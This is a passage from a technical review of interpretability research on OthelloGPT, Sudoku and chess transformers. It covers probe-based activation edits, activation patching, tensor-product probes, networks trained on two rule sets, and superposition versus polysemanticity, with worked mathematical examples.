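The main result has held up in later work. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also reported near-perfect edits with simple probe directions. Lee and colleagues got close to zero errors on 1,000 test cases, even when they edited several squares at once. Karvonen applied vector addition to a chess model and noted that permanently adding the vector to a layer's bias makes the same edit with no extra computation per run.

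Edits can also show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

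### One layer or all of them

Li and colleagues changed the network's moves by editing its representation of the board at every layer from some point onwards, including after the last layer. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe's output matched the new board, but the network did not produce the moves that go with it. The successful edits must therefore work through the layers in between, rather than write the new moves directly into the output.

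The edit has to be repeated at several layers because the network tends to undo a single edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of C4 at layer 5, and the probe found the original colour again at layer 6. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped restoring it. Attention heads keep bringing in information from earlier positions, which the edit does not change. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and suggest that later layers either read leftover information from earlier ones or undo the edit.

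Single-layer edits work to some extent. Hazineh and colleagues took two possible next moves at the same point in a game. They ran the network on the second move and changed the activation at one layer so that the probe's output matched the board after the first. They then compared the network's output scores with those it produces after the first move. They used cosine similarity averaged over 50 games, so their results cannot be compared directly with the error counts above. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.

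The failure at the last two layers fits Li and colleagues' explanation that too little computation remains after the edit. This may also explain why the one-layer network encoded the board without using it. If the edited activation comes after that network's single layer, only a linear map follows, which cannot combine two conditions such as "D4 is white" and "D5 is black".

Late in the game, the two kinds of edit give different results. Hazineh and colleagues found little effect and suspected that the network relies on surface statistics instead. Nanda and colleagues found that edits after move 30 still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Both findings may be right, because Nanda and colleagues edited more layers and used a different measure. The network can still derive moves from an edited board at this stage, but changing one layer may not be enough to make it do so.

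According to Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, one layer may be enough to read a world model, but a researcher may have to edit several to control it, because the network can build and use the model across layers.

### Activation patching

The second method replaces an activation with one from another run, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes. A researcher picks two inputs that differ in some important respect, runs the network on the first and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the network on the second input, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves towards that of the first run. Repeating this for each head and MLP shows which of them carry the difference between the inputs.

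If White had answered C5 with C6 instead of C4, the move would have trapped D5 and turned it white. D4 would have stayed black, and Black's legal moves would have been C7, D6, E3 and F4. A researcher could save activations from this game and insert them into a run on C5, C4.

Overwriting the whole residual stream at the second move would be uninformative because the first move is the same in both games, so the network would reproduce its output for C5, C6. The researcher has to replace something smaller, such as the output of one attention head. Even then, the patch carries every difference between the games that passes through that head, including which squares are filled. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise choosing inputs that differ as little as possible.

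The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting an activation from a "corrupted" run into a normal one tests whether the original activation was necessary for the normal output, while the reverse patch tests whether the normal activation is sufficient to restore that output. The two tests can give different results because of how Othello's rules work.

To play D3, Black needs D4 to be white and D5 to be black. Breaking either condition makes the move illegal, but if both are broken, restoring only one has no effect. C3, however, is legal along two lines, one through C4 and the other through D4. Changing D4 leaves C3 legal, so the necessity test would miss D4's contribution. Restoring the line through D4 on a board where neither line works would reveal it. Li and colleagues had this problem with their square-by-square edits, which did not cancel a move that captured discs along more than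 one line.

A network may also have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. Nanda found signs of redundancy in OthelloGPT, which was trained with dropout. A weak effect from disabling a component is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use it.

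Researchers can combine patching with a probe by replacing only the part of the activation that lies along a direction $d$ of length 1:

$$\hat{x} = x + \big((x_{\text{source}} - x) \cdot d\big)\, d$$

The other run then determines the size of the edit, and the researcher does not have to choose a scale.

### Choosing the scale

With vector addition, the researcher has to choose a scale, and that choice can make the result look better than it is. Nanda tried scales from 0 to 16 in his first edits and found that the value mattered a fair bit. Lee and colleagues tried ten values from 0.25 to 2.5 on every test case, and every combination of values when they edited several squares. If they kept the best result, each single edit had ten chances to match the new board, and each pair of edits had a hundred. A fairer control than the null baseline would give a random direction the same number of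 attempts.

Tuning each case separately does not seem essential. Chawla and colleagues used a fixed scale of 5 at all eight layers and could still steer the predicted moves, although they say this value is not fully optimised and may be too strong. The gradient method of Li and colleagues was also robust to changes in step size and number of steps. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* that the scale for a chess transformer should fall exponentially as the input gets longer. A researcher could fix such a rule in advance and apply it to every test case.

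### Activations the network never produces

An edit can push an activation outside the range that occurs in ordinary games, and the later layers' behaviour may then be poor evidence of how they normally work. This can happen even when the edit uses values from real runs. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$. If a researcher takes the horizontal coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the vertical one from $(0, r)$, the result is $(r, r)$, which lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle.

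Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* and show that three common methods produce unnatural activations in practice. They consider the difference harmless if later layers ignore it, but a problem if it switches on a normally inactive pathway, since this can produce the output the researcher hoped for. An extra training objective for learned interventions reduced the divergence in a language model with no loss of accuracy, though they present it only as an initial solution.

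Those experiments did not include OthelloGPT. The best reply to the same concern about OthelloGPT is the precision of the edits, including edits to boards that no legal game can reach. An inactive pathway might raise the probability of one move by accident, but it could hardly produce the full set of legal moves for nearly all of 1,000 edited boards unless it computed them from the board. The edits are therefore strong evidence that OthelloGPT contains a mechanism that computes legal moves from the board, but weaker evidence that it relies on this mechanism alone in ordinary play.

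### The direction that reads and the direction the network reads

A successful edit also does not prove that the probe has found the direction the network uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a direction can give misleading results. For example, suppose a layer's three coordinates $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ always have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Only the third coordinate carries $x$ to the output. The first varies with $x$ but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

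If we patch a run with $x = 0$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, using values from a run with $x = 1$, the layer becomes $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ and the output is 1, as in the second run. The patch looks like a complete success, even though the third coordinate has not changed.

It is a warning sign when patching a single direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts a case in which patching a direction in an MLP reduced a language model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. Comparing the two effects would miss the example above, where they are equal. Patches to the residual stream, where researchers edit OthelloGPT, may be less prone to the illusion. Researchers also train Othello probes only to predict the board, so they don't select the directions for their effect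 on the output.

A probe selected for how well it predicts a property can include directions that correlate with the property but have little influence on later layers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting language-model probes to influential directions lowered their median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but made them substantially better for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) likewise found that the direction that best predicts a concept differs from the one that best steers towards it.

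Othello edits can work even when their direction is imprecise. Chawla and colleagues found that a probe for one set of rules could edit boards under another almost as well as the matching probe, although the cosine similarity between their directions was only about 0.67. A vector at that angle has about two-thirds of its length along the matching direction, and scaling up the edit can make up the difference. A low error count therefore shows that the edit has a large enough component along a direction the network uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls such a direction a "control handle", which need not be a variable in the network's own computation.

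Better evidence comes from the network's weights, which do not depend on the probe. The vectors that first-layer heads add for a played square are strongly opposed to the probe's "empty" direction. Nanda also compared the probe's directions with the input weights of the layer-5 neuron that had led him to the labels "mine" and "theirs". The neuron seems to respond when a square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is "theirs" and the one beyond is "mine", which is the condition for a legal move. This shows that at least one neuron uses the directions the probe found, but Nanda had not looked closely at many neurons, so it does not show that most of them do.

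## Which units does the model represent: squares, rules or combinations?

A probe can find only the properties that its designer has labelled. Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "theirs", for example, turned a poor result into a nearly perfect one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that with these labels a linear probe on OthelloGPT closes 92% of the gap between a strong baseline and perfect accuracy. Most of the probes and edits described so far treat the board as a list of squares, so their success does not rule out that the network divides up the task differently.

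Three studies from 2026 consider units other than the individual square. In Sudoku, rows, columns and boxes fit a network's activations better than cells do. In Othello, a smaller set of shared parts can generate the directions for all the individual squares. A network trained on two versions of Othello uses much the same directions for both boards.

### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

A Sudoku player fills a 9×9 grid so that every digit from 1 to 9 appears once in each row, each column and each 3×3 box. The rows, columns and boxes make 27 groups, and every cell belongs to three of them. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if none of the cell's three groups contains it.

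Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, took a cell's candidates as the unit. They made a Sudoku transformer predict a digit for every empty cell and compared its top-scoring digits with the candidates a solver program had left for that cell. On puzzles the network solved, the overlap rose from 93% with 35 cells filled to 99% with 75. The comparison uses only the network's output, and the solver's candidate count sets how many digits are compared, so it doesn't show how the network stores the candidates.

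*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) studies a similar network, with eight layers and a 576-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 729 ways to place a digit in a cell. It learned from the solving traces of 2.7 million puzzles, including the solver's wrong guesses, and solves 97.5% of new puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three families of probes on the activation at the marker that follows the last clue, before the network has placed any digit.

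| Question the probe answers | Number of probes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| Is digit $d$ a candidate for this cell? | 729 | 100% (layers 4 to 6) |
| Is digit $d$ present in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% (middle layers) |

The two perfect scores are strict because an answer counts only if every yes-or-no prediction in a set is right, such as the predictions for all nine digits in a cell.

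In the middle layers, the success of the group probes can explain that of the candidate probes. Let $p_{S,d}$ be 1 if digit $d$ is present in group $S$ and 0 if it is not. The digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when all three of the cell's groups lack it, so the score

$$\tfrac12 - p_{\text{row},d} - p_{\text{column},d} - p_{\text{box},d}$$

is positive for candidates and negative for every other digit. This is a weighted sum with a threshold, which is all that a linear probe computes. It works only if each stored $p$ takes nearly the same two values on every grid. A group probe needs less, just a threshold between "present" and "absent". That may be why the group probes stay perfect in the last layer while the candidate probes get much worse.

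The group facts do not determine which digit is in each cell. Suppose one grid has 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, and a second, otherwise identical grid has them in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. In both grids the 5s occupy rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 4, and the first two boxes. All 243 facts are the same for both grids, so no function of them, linear or not, can determine which cells hold the 5s. A probe can still predict cell contents well, because the digit in a filled cell must appear in that cell's row, column and box, and in a sparse grid few other digits appear in all three. This may be how the cell probes reach 80%.

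The perfect scores need careful interpretation because, when only the clues are on the grid, all three properties are also linear functions of the input. For example, a legal grid has at most one 5 in row 1, so counting the clue tokens that put a 5 in row 1 gives $p$ directly. Occupancy in Othello was a weak target for the same reason. The imperfect cell probes are more informative. The input includes each clue's digit and cell, but at this position that information is harder to read than the totals for each group. One possible reason is that 576 dimensions have room for mutually orthogonal directions for all 243 group facts, but not for all 729 combinations of cell and digit.

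The angles between the candidate probes fit this account. If each candidate direction is the sum of three group directions of equal length and at right angles to one another, then the directions for the same digit in two cells that share $n$ groups should have a cosine similarity of $n/3$. That predicts 0.33 for one shared group, 0.67 for two and 0 for none. At layer 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33, 0.65 and close to 0. They do not report the similarities for probes on artificial activations that store every cell separately. These might not be zero, because cells in the same row tend to have the same candidates.

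The group directions settle at layer 4. Probes trained at layers 4 to 7 work almost perfectly at one another's layers, whereas those trained at layers 1 to 3 fail at every later layer. As the puzzle fills up, the exact-match accuracy of probes trained on the clues falls towards zero because their threshold was set on sparse grids, where most digits were absent. The network still retains the information, since a measure that checks only whether the probe scores present digits above absent ones stays at 1.0 throughout the solution.

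### Which parts of the Sudoku network use the groups?

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested the directions by patching. They paired each of 300 grids with the grid one step later, after a digit $d$ had been placed in a cell. They then edited the earlier grid's activation, replacing its components along the probe directions for $d$ in the cell's row, column and box with those from the later grid's activation. The edited activation represents $d$ as already present in all three groups, so the network should now treat that placement as illegal. At layer 4, the placement's score before the softmax fell from 16.8 to −7.9, and the network's top prediction changed in more than 99% of cases. The new prediction was a legal placement on the original grid 73% of the time, so the edit had not simply broken the network.

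The effect is large but not specific enough to be conclusive. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no comparison with random directions. Editing the earliest layer, where the group representation has not yet formed, also lowered the score by 14 points, so something else probably contributes to the drop. Late edits may lower the score directly, because the vectors that turn the final stream into scores are similar for placements that share a digit and a group.

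Another Sudoku network shows why the comparison with random directions matters. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a recurrent network that takes in a whole grid and refines its solution over 16 steps. Linear probes detected with about 90% accuracy whether a row, column or box broke the rules, but removing the probes' directions harmed the network no more than removing random ones.

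The attention heads provide better evidence that the transformer uses groups. Several heads in the middle layers gather information mainly from one box, or from a block of three rows or three columns. They lower the scores of digits already present in a group and raise those of absent digits. In a test that does not depend on the probes, Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled three such heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average. Scores for illegal placements rose by 0.9 to 1.7 in the region the head covers and fell by 0.1 to 0.2 in a comparable control region elsewhere.

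In the last layer, the unit is the cell again. Before the final MLP, the correct digit already outscores the other eight in 98.8% of naked singles, which are cells with only one candidate left. Ninety-one neurons in that MLP respond only when their own cell is a naked single (71 cells have one of these neurons and 10 have two). Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount, so the correct digit keeps its lead and the cell's scores rise relative to those of other cells.

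Kniazev and Fijalkow checked this on 1,000 grids with at least two naked singles by disabling the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The correct digit's score fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other naked single rose by 0.66. So the network seems to store constraints by group and choose its next placement by cell. All these results come from one architecture and one type of puzzle.

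### Othello squares built from shared parts

An ordinary linear probe for Othello does not link "D4 is mine" to "D4 is theirs" or to "D5 is mine". Lee and colleagues asked whether the probe's 192 directions share parts. They used Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, proposed in 1990, which describes a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. In Othello the roles are the squares and the fillers are the states "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

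Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$, and each state $c$ has a vector $f_c$. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a matrix, $r_s f_c^\top$, that binds the state to the square. If $y(s)$ is the state of square $s$, the whole board is the sum

$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^\top$$

Take only two squares, D4 and D5, on a board where D4 is "theirs" and D5 is "mine". Let $r_{D4} = (1, 0)$ and $r_{D5} = (0, 1)$, and let $f_{\text{mine}} = (1, 1)$, $f_{\text{theirs}} = (1, -1)$ and $f_{\text{empty}} = (-1, 0)$. Then

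$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score for state $c$ on square $s$ comes from multiplying on both sides:

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

For D4, $r_s^\top B$ is the top row, $(1, -1)$. The scores are 0 for "mine", 2 for "theirs" and −1 for "empty", so the answer is correctly "theirs". Adding $r_{D4}(f_{\text{mine}} - f_{\text{theirs}})^\top$ to $B$ would change the disc to "mine". The same difference between state vectors works on every other square.

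In practice the probe has to find $B$ in the activation $x$. It learns a linear map $M$ from $x$ to $B$, along with the vectors for squares and states, from the same labels as an ordinary probe. For any one square and state, the score is still a linear function of $x$. The factored probe is therefore a linear probe whose directions must come from shared parts:

$$\tilde{w}_{s,c} = M^\top \mathrm{vec}(r_s f_c^\top)$$

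where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes a matrix out as one long vector.

With 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, the probe reached 99% accuracy. It has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. Nearly four-fifths of this saving is possible without shared structure. The softmax depends only on the differences between the three scores, so two directions per square are enough, and an ordinary probe would need only 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 weights.

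Lee and colleagues then compared the directions $\tilde{w}_{s,c}$ with the directions of separately trained linear probes. With 64 dimensions for the squares, the match was almost perfect, but this is uninformative because each square can then have its own axis and the factored probe merely rewrites the linear one. The compressed probes are a real test, and with 56 dimensions the cosine similarities were still high.

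They also checked whether any compression would do as well. Truncated singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix with fewer numbers, reached only 85% accuracy at the same size as the factored probe and needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favors the factored probe, because they trained it to be accurate at its size, while truncation shrinks weights trained without a size limit.

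The vectors for the squares reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board, and the number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. To see how much of this comes from the game itself, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on real Othello boards encoded with random vectors. Board distance then explained 24% of the variance, compared with 3% for boards with randomly chosen colours. The statistics of Othello therefore account for only part of the geometry.

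These comparisons matter because the factors are not unique. Stretching the square vectors and undoing the stretch in $M$ leaves the scores exactly the same but can change how similar the vectors are to each other. Lee and colleagues therefore do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or keeps squares and states in separate places. Editing the board through $B$ and editing it with ordinary directions both gave almost no errors, so we cannot use the edits to choose between the two descriptions.

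Stronger causal evidence comes from simpler networks. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. When they replaced each activation with one rebuilt from vectors for positions and symbols, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. They also derived a linear probe for each position from the same vectors, without training, and these probes were largely as accurate as trained ones. Zhang and McCoy too had to specify the roles (positions) and fillers (symbols) by hand.

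### One network, two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues varied the game. They trained networks of OthelloGPT's size on single games and on equal mixtures of two, using standard Othello and three variants:

- NoMidFlip flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
- DelFlank starts from a more open position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs from the board.
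- Iago is standard Othello with the tokens for the squares shuffled.

For each mixed network, they fitted one set of probes to standard games and another to the variant, and measured the cosine similarity between matching directions. They then found the rotation that best aligned the two sets at each layer and measured the similarity again.

| Directions compared | Before rotation | After rotation |
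|---|---|---|
| Othello and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | up to 0.05 higher |
| Othello and DelFlank | about 0.67 | over 0.90 in most layers |
| Othello and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random baseline | 0.03 | 0.68 |

A rotation in 512 dimensions can bring two unrelated sets of 192 directions to a similarity of 0.68, so 0.68 is the baseline for the figures after rotation. For DelFlank, the similarity of 0.67 before rotation is more striking than the figure after it.

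A rotation experiment adds to the table's support for the Iago result. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to activations from matching games, pooled across layers, then tested it on new games. When they fed in standard moves and rotated the residual stream at any one of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost as well as it normally does. The directions seem to change with the tokens while keeping the same arrangement. Chawla and colleagues note that this does not establish whether the network has one board representation or two with the same shape.

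Probes fitted to one game can also be used to edit the model's representation of the board in a game with different rules, which suggests that the games share a representation. But the same sequence of moves can be legal in two games and produce different boards, with different legal next moves. For example, when a move traps a line of three discs, all three flip in standard Othello, but only the outer two flip in NoMidFlip.

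The best prediction then combines both games, weighted by how probable each one is:

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V_g(s)]}{|V_g(s)|}$$

Here $s$ is the sequence so far, $V_g(s)$ is the set of legal next moves in game $g$, and the numerator is 1 if $x$ is in that set and 0 if not. Because the training games are random, the weights follow from the number of legal moves at each step. Suppose both games are equally probable, and the next move is one of 10 legal moves in standard Othello but one of 8 in NoMidFlip. The move has probability 1/10 in standard Othello and 1/8 in NoMidFlip, so the probability of NoMidFlip rises from 0.5 to about 0.56.

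The network trained on both games uses different directions for the two games mainly for squares where the boards are likely to differ. By the last layer, the probability that a square's state differs between the games explains 95% of the variance in how similar its two directions are. The directions for "empty" are almost identical, as expected, because a filled square stays filled in both games.

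The network also represents which game is more probable. Up to layer 4, probes for this do no better than a probe on the raw moves, but from layer 5 they are about 90% accurate. Adding a vector at layer 5 that points from standard Othello to NoMidFlip shifts the predicted moves towards NoMidFlip, but adding it at other layers has little effect. The vector barely changes the board that probes read from later layers.

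Chawla and colleagues see a tension because the two sets of board directions carry different information but seem interchangeable in edits. The edits may be too coarse to separate them, since at a cosine similarity of 0.95, adding one game's direction is almost the same as adding the other's.

The mixture with DelFlank gave a different result. DelFlank allows so many moves that its random games soon become illegal in standard Othello. Of 20 million, only about 19 would still be legal at move 10, so a longer sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from standard Othello. On such sequences, layer-5 probes recover the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the residual stream towards DelFlank at layer 1 raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%. The network evidently does not maintain an accurate second board when that board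 would almost never help with prediction. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and tested only pairs of games in equal proportions.

### Do the studies disagree?

Kniazev and Fijalkow contrast their result with earlier work on board games, which found one feature per square. Most of the difference probably comes from the games. Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on which disc is on which square along a line, so a network that kept only totals for each row would lose that information. In Sudoku, whether a digit is legal in a cell depends only on which digits are already in that cell's row, column and box. Both networks seem to represent the quantities that their next calculation requires.

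Several descriptions can also fit the same network. Cao and colleagues trained probes on OthelloGPT for rules instead of squares. The probes distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, those that trap no pieces, and those that only the opponent could have played. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83. These results are compatible with the network representing the board, because it could work out legality from that representation. Cao and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the directions affect the network's predictions.

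Two descriptions of a network compete only if they predict different results. In Sudoku, the cell and group descriptions do, because cell probes should have been perfect if the network stored each cell's contents as a clean linear feature. The ordinary and factored descriptions of Othello mostly predict the same results, since both can be used to read and edit the board about equally well. Examining the network's components might show which description is better, as examining the attention heads did for Sudoku, but Lee and colleagues did not look for heads or neurons that handle squares and states separately. They also point out that researchers using their method must know in advance what structure to look for. The group and rule probes have the same limitation, because the researchers took the labels from the rules of the game.

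## Why do neurons and directions carry more than one meaning?

One way to look for features without labels is to note what activates each of a network's neurons. This works well for some neurons, such as those in the Sudoku network that respond only when a particular cell has a single candidate left. Many others seem to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. A direction that a probe finds can also carry more than one property, which is called entanglement. These are separate problems, and either can occur without superposition, although researchers often blame it for both.

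### Telling the three problems apart

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated properties. Features are entangled when a researcher cannot read or change one without the other, because they share directions or because they occur together.

| Problem | Test | Positive result |
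|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Measure the angles between feature directions and check whether one decoder recovers every feature | The decoder recovers more features than there are dimensions |
| Polysemanticity | Collect the inputs that activate one neuron | Unrelated properties each activate it on their own |
| Entanglement | Change one property and hold the other fixed | The reading of the other property changes too |

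This report takes its test for superposition from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which requires that the features' directions overlap and that the features can still be recovered. If two directions overlap so much that no decoder can recover the features, the network has lost information and is not storing both.

Their example of polysemanticity without superposition has two features, $a$ and $b$, each with its own neuron. Rotating this code by 45° gives $a$ the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b$ the direction $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so both neurons now respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so a dot product with each one recovers its feature exactly, and an edit along one does not change the other feature.

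A neuron may also look polysemantic because the researcher is using the wrong labels. For example, Nanda's layer-5 neuron in OthelloGPT seemed to have two opposite meanings with the labels "black" and "white" but has only one with "mine" and "theirs". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a neuron that seems to combine several concepts may be responding to a word they share.

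As an example of entanglement alone, suppose $a$ and $b$ each have their own neuron, but every recorded input contains both or neither. A probe for $a$ that takes half its score from each neuron is right on all of these inputs. When $a$ occurs without $b$, the probe returns 0.5, and adding the probe's direction to the activation changes both neurons. The network represents $a$ and $b$ separately, and the probe mixes them because they always occur together in the recorded data.

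### A network with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks so small that they could specify every feature in advance. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Feature $x_i$ is 0 with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

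$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with the same direction, adds a bias $b_i$ and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, the weight of an error on it.

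Storing another feature removes the error caused by leaving it out, but if its direction overlaps with those of other features, it distorts the values read out for them. Elhage and colleagues call these two effects feature benefit and interference. Without the ReLU, interference always outweighs the benefit, so the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are usually active. As they become sparser, it begins to store additional features at angles other than 90°, starting with the less important ones. In two dimensions, it arranges five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, as a regular pentagon.

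To see why sparsity matters, one can split the loss by the number of features active at once:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{n} (1-S)^k\, S^{\,n-k} L_k$$

Here $L_k$ is the total loss over all patterns with $k$ active features. When $S$ is close to 1, nearly all the weight falls on patterns with zero or one active features, so large errors on the rest add little to the weighted loss.

When a network has one dimension for two features, it ignores the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores the two in opposite directions. A small change in sparsity or importance can suddenly move the network from one of these solutions to another.

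### Three features at 120 degrees

Place three features in two dimensions at equal angles:

$$W_1 = (1, 0), \qquad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two is −0.5. The readings below are for biases of zero and a value of 1 for every active feature.

| Active features | $h$ | Readings before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Squared error |
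|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active, the interference on the other two is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active, each subtracts 0.5 from the other, halving both. When all three are active, they cancel out.

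Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected error is

$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5 + p^3 \times 3 = 1.5\,p^2(1+p)$$

The alternative is to give two features an axis each and always guess the average, $p$, for the third, which gives an error of $p(1-p)$. The triangle is better whenever $p$ is below 1/3. At $p = 0.05$ its error is 0.004, compared with 0.048 for the alternative, while at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.56, compared with 0.25. Features can therefore share space with little error only when they are sparse.

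The triangle can also give an example of superposition without the other two problems. Suppose three MLP neurons each read one of the directions, and no two features are ever active together. Each neuron then responds to a single feature, and replacing $W_1$ with $W_2$ in the activation changes the readings from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) with no side effects. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines a measure of interference that is zero for features that never occur together, whatever the angle between them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) holds that modifying one overlapping feature inevitably perturbs the others. That is true of the dot products, but a later ReLU can remove the perturbation.

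How much a network loses also depends on the decoder. In the row with two active features, $h$ still contains enough information for a decoder more powerful than a ReLU to recover the feature values. Adding the same amount to all three features leaves $h$ unchanged, so if at least one of them is known to be zero, only one combination of values fits. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can recover the values in the last row, because the activation is identical to that of an empty input.

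They also work through a case with two features stored in one dimension as $h = a - b$. A linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A readout with a ReLU explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$. A poor linear score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent. This problem affects board probes less because they only choose a class. In this example, a threshold on $h$ detects $a$ correctly except when both features are active.

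### Dozens of squares at once

An Othello board doesn't look sparse. After 30 moves, 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, and every square, including the empty ones, is in some state. If the features of different squares shared directions as the three features do in the triangle, their interference would add up at every move.

OthelloGPT doesn't need to do this. Exactly one of a square's three states, "mine", "theirs" and "empty", is true at any time, so their directions can be 120° apart in two dimensions, and the row of the table where the readout is exact always applies. The whole board then takes 64 × 2 = 128 of the 512 dimensions, with no overlap between squares. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that a network that may have to represent all its items at once can avoid interference by using a code without superposition.

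This calculation only shows what would fit, and the network may do something else. Lee and colleagues could edit several squares at once, which suggests that squares interfere little with each other. Their compressed probe worked with 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions, fewer than 128, so some of its directions for different squares must overlap. But they imposed that limit on the probe, so it doesn't show how many dimensions the network uses. The residual stream also has to hold other information, such as the moves played, the discs just flipped and the legal replies. Some of this, such as the flipped discs, is much sparser than the board and therefore a better candidate for superposition.

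Chess is different because its 768 facts about pieces and squares outnumber the 512 dimensions. At most 32 of them are true at once, or about 4%. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the overlap among $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

For chess this minimum is 384, or 0.5 per feature, spread over the 767 others. If the network achieved it and the overlaps had random signs, the 31 other pieces on a full board would disturb each reading by about 0.14 (one standard deviation), against a signal of 1. Directions chosen at random would give about 0.25. Interference of 0.14 rarely pushes a reading across a threshold of 0.5, so a chess network could overlap its piece features and still keep a usable record of a full board. The interference depends on how many features are active together compared with the number of dimensions.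 The estimate also ignores the rule that a square holds only one piece, which lets the 12 facts about each square overlap with less interference.

### Features that occur together

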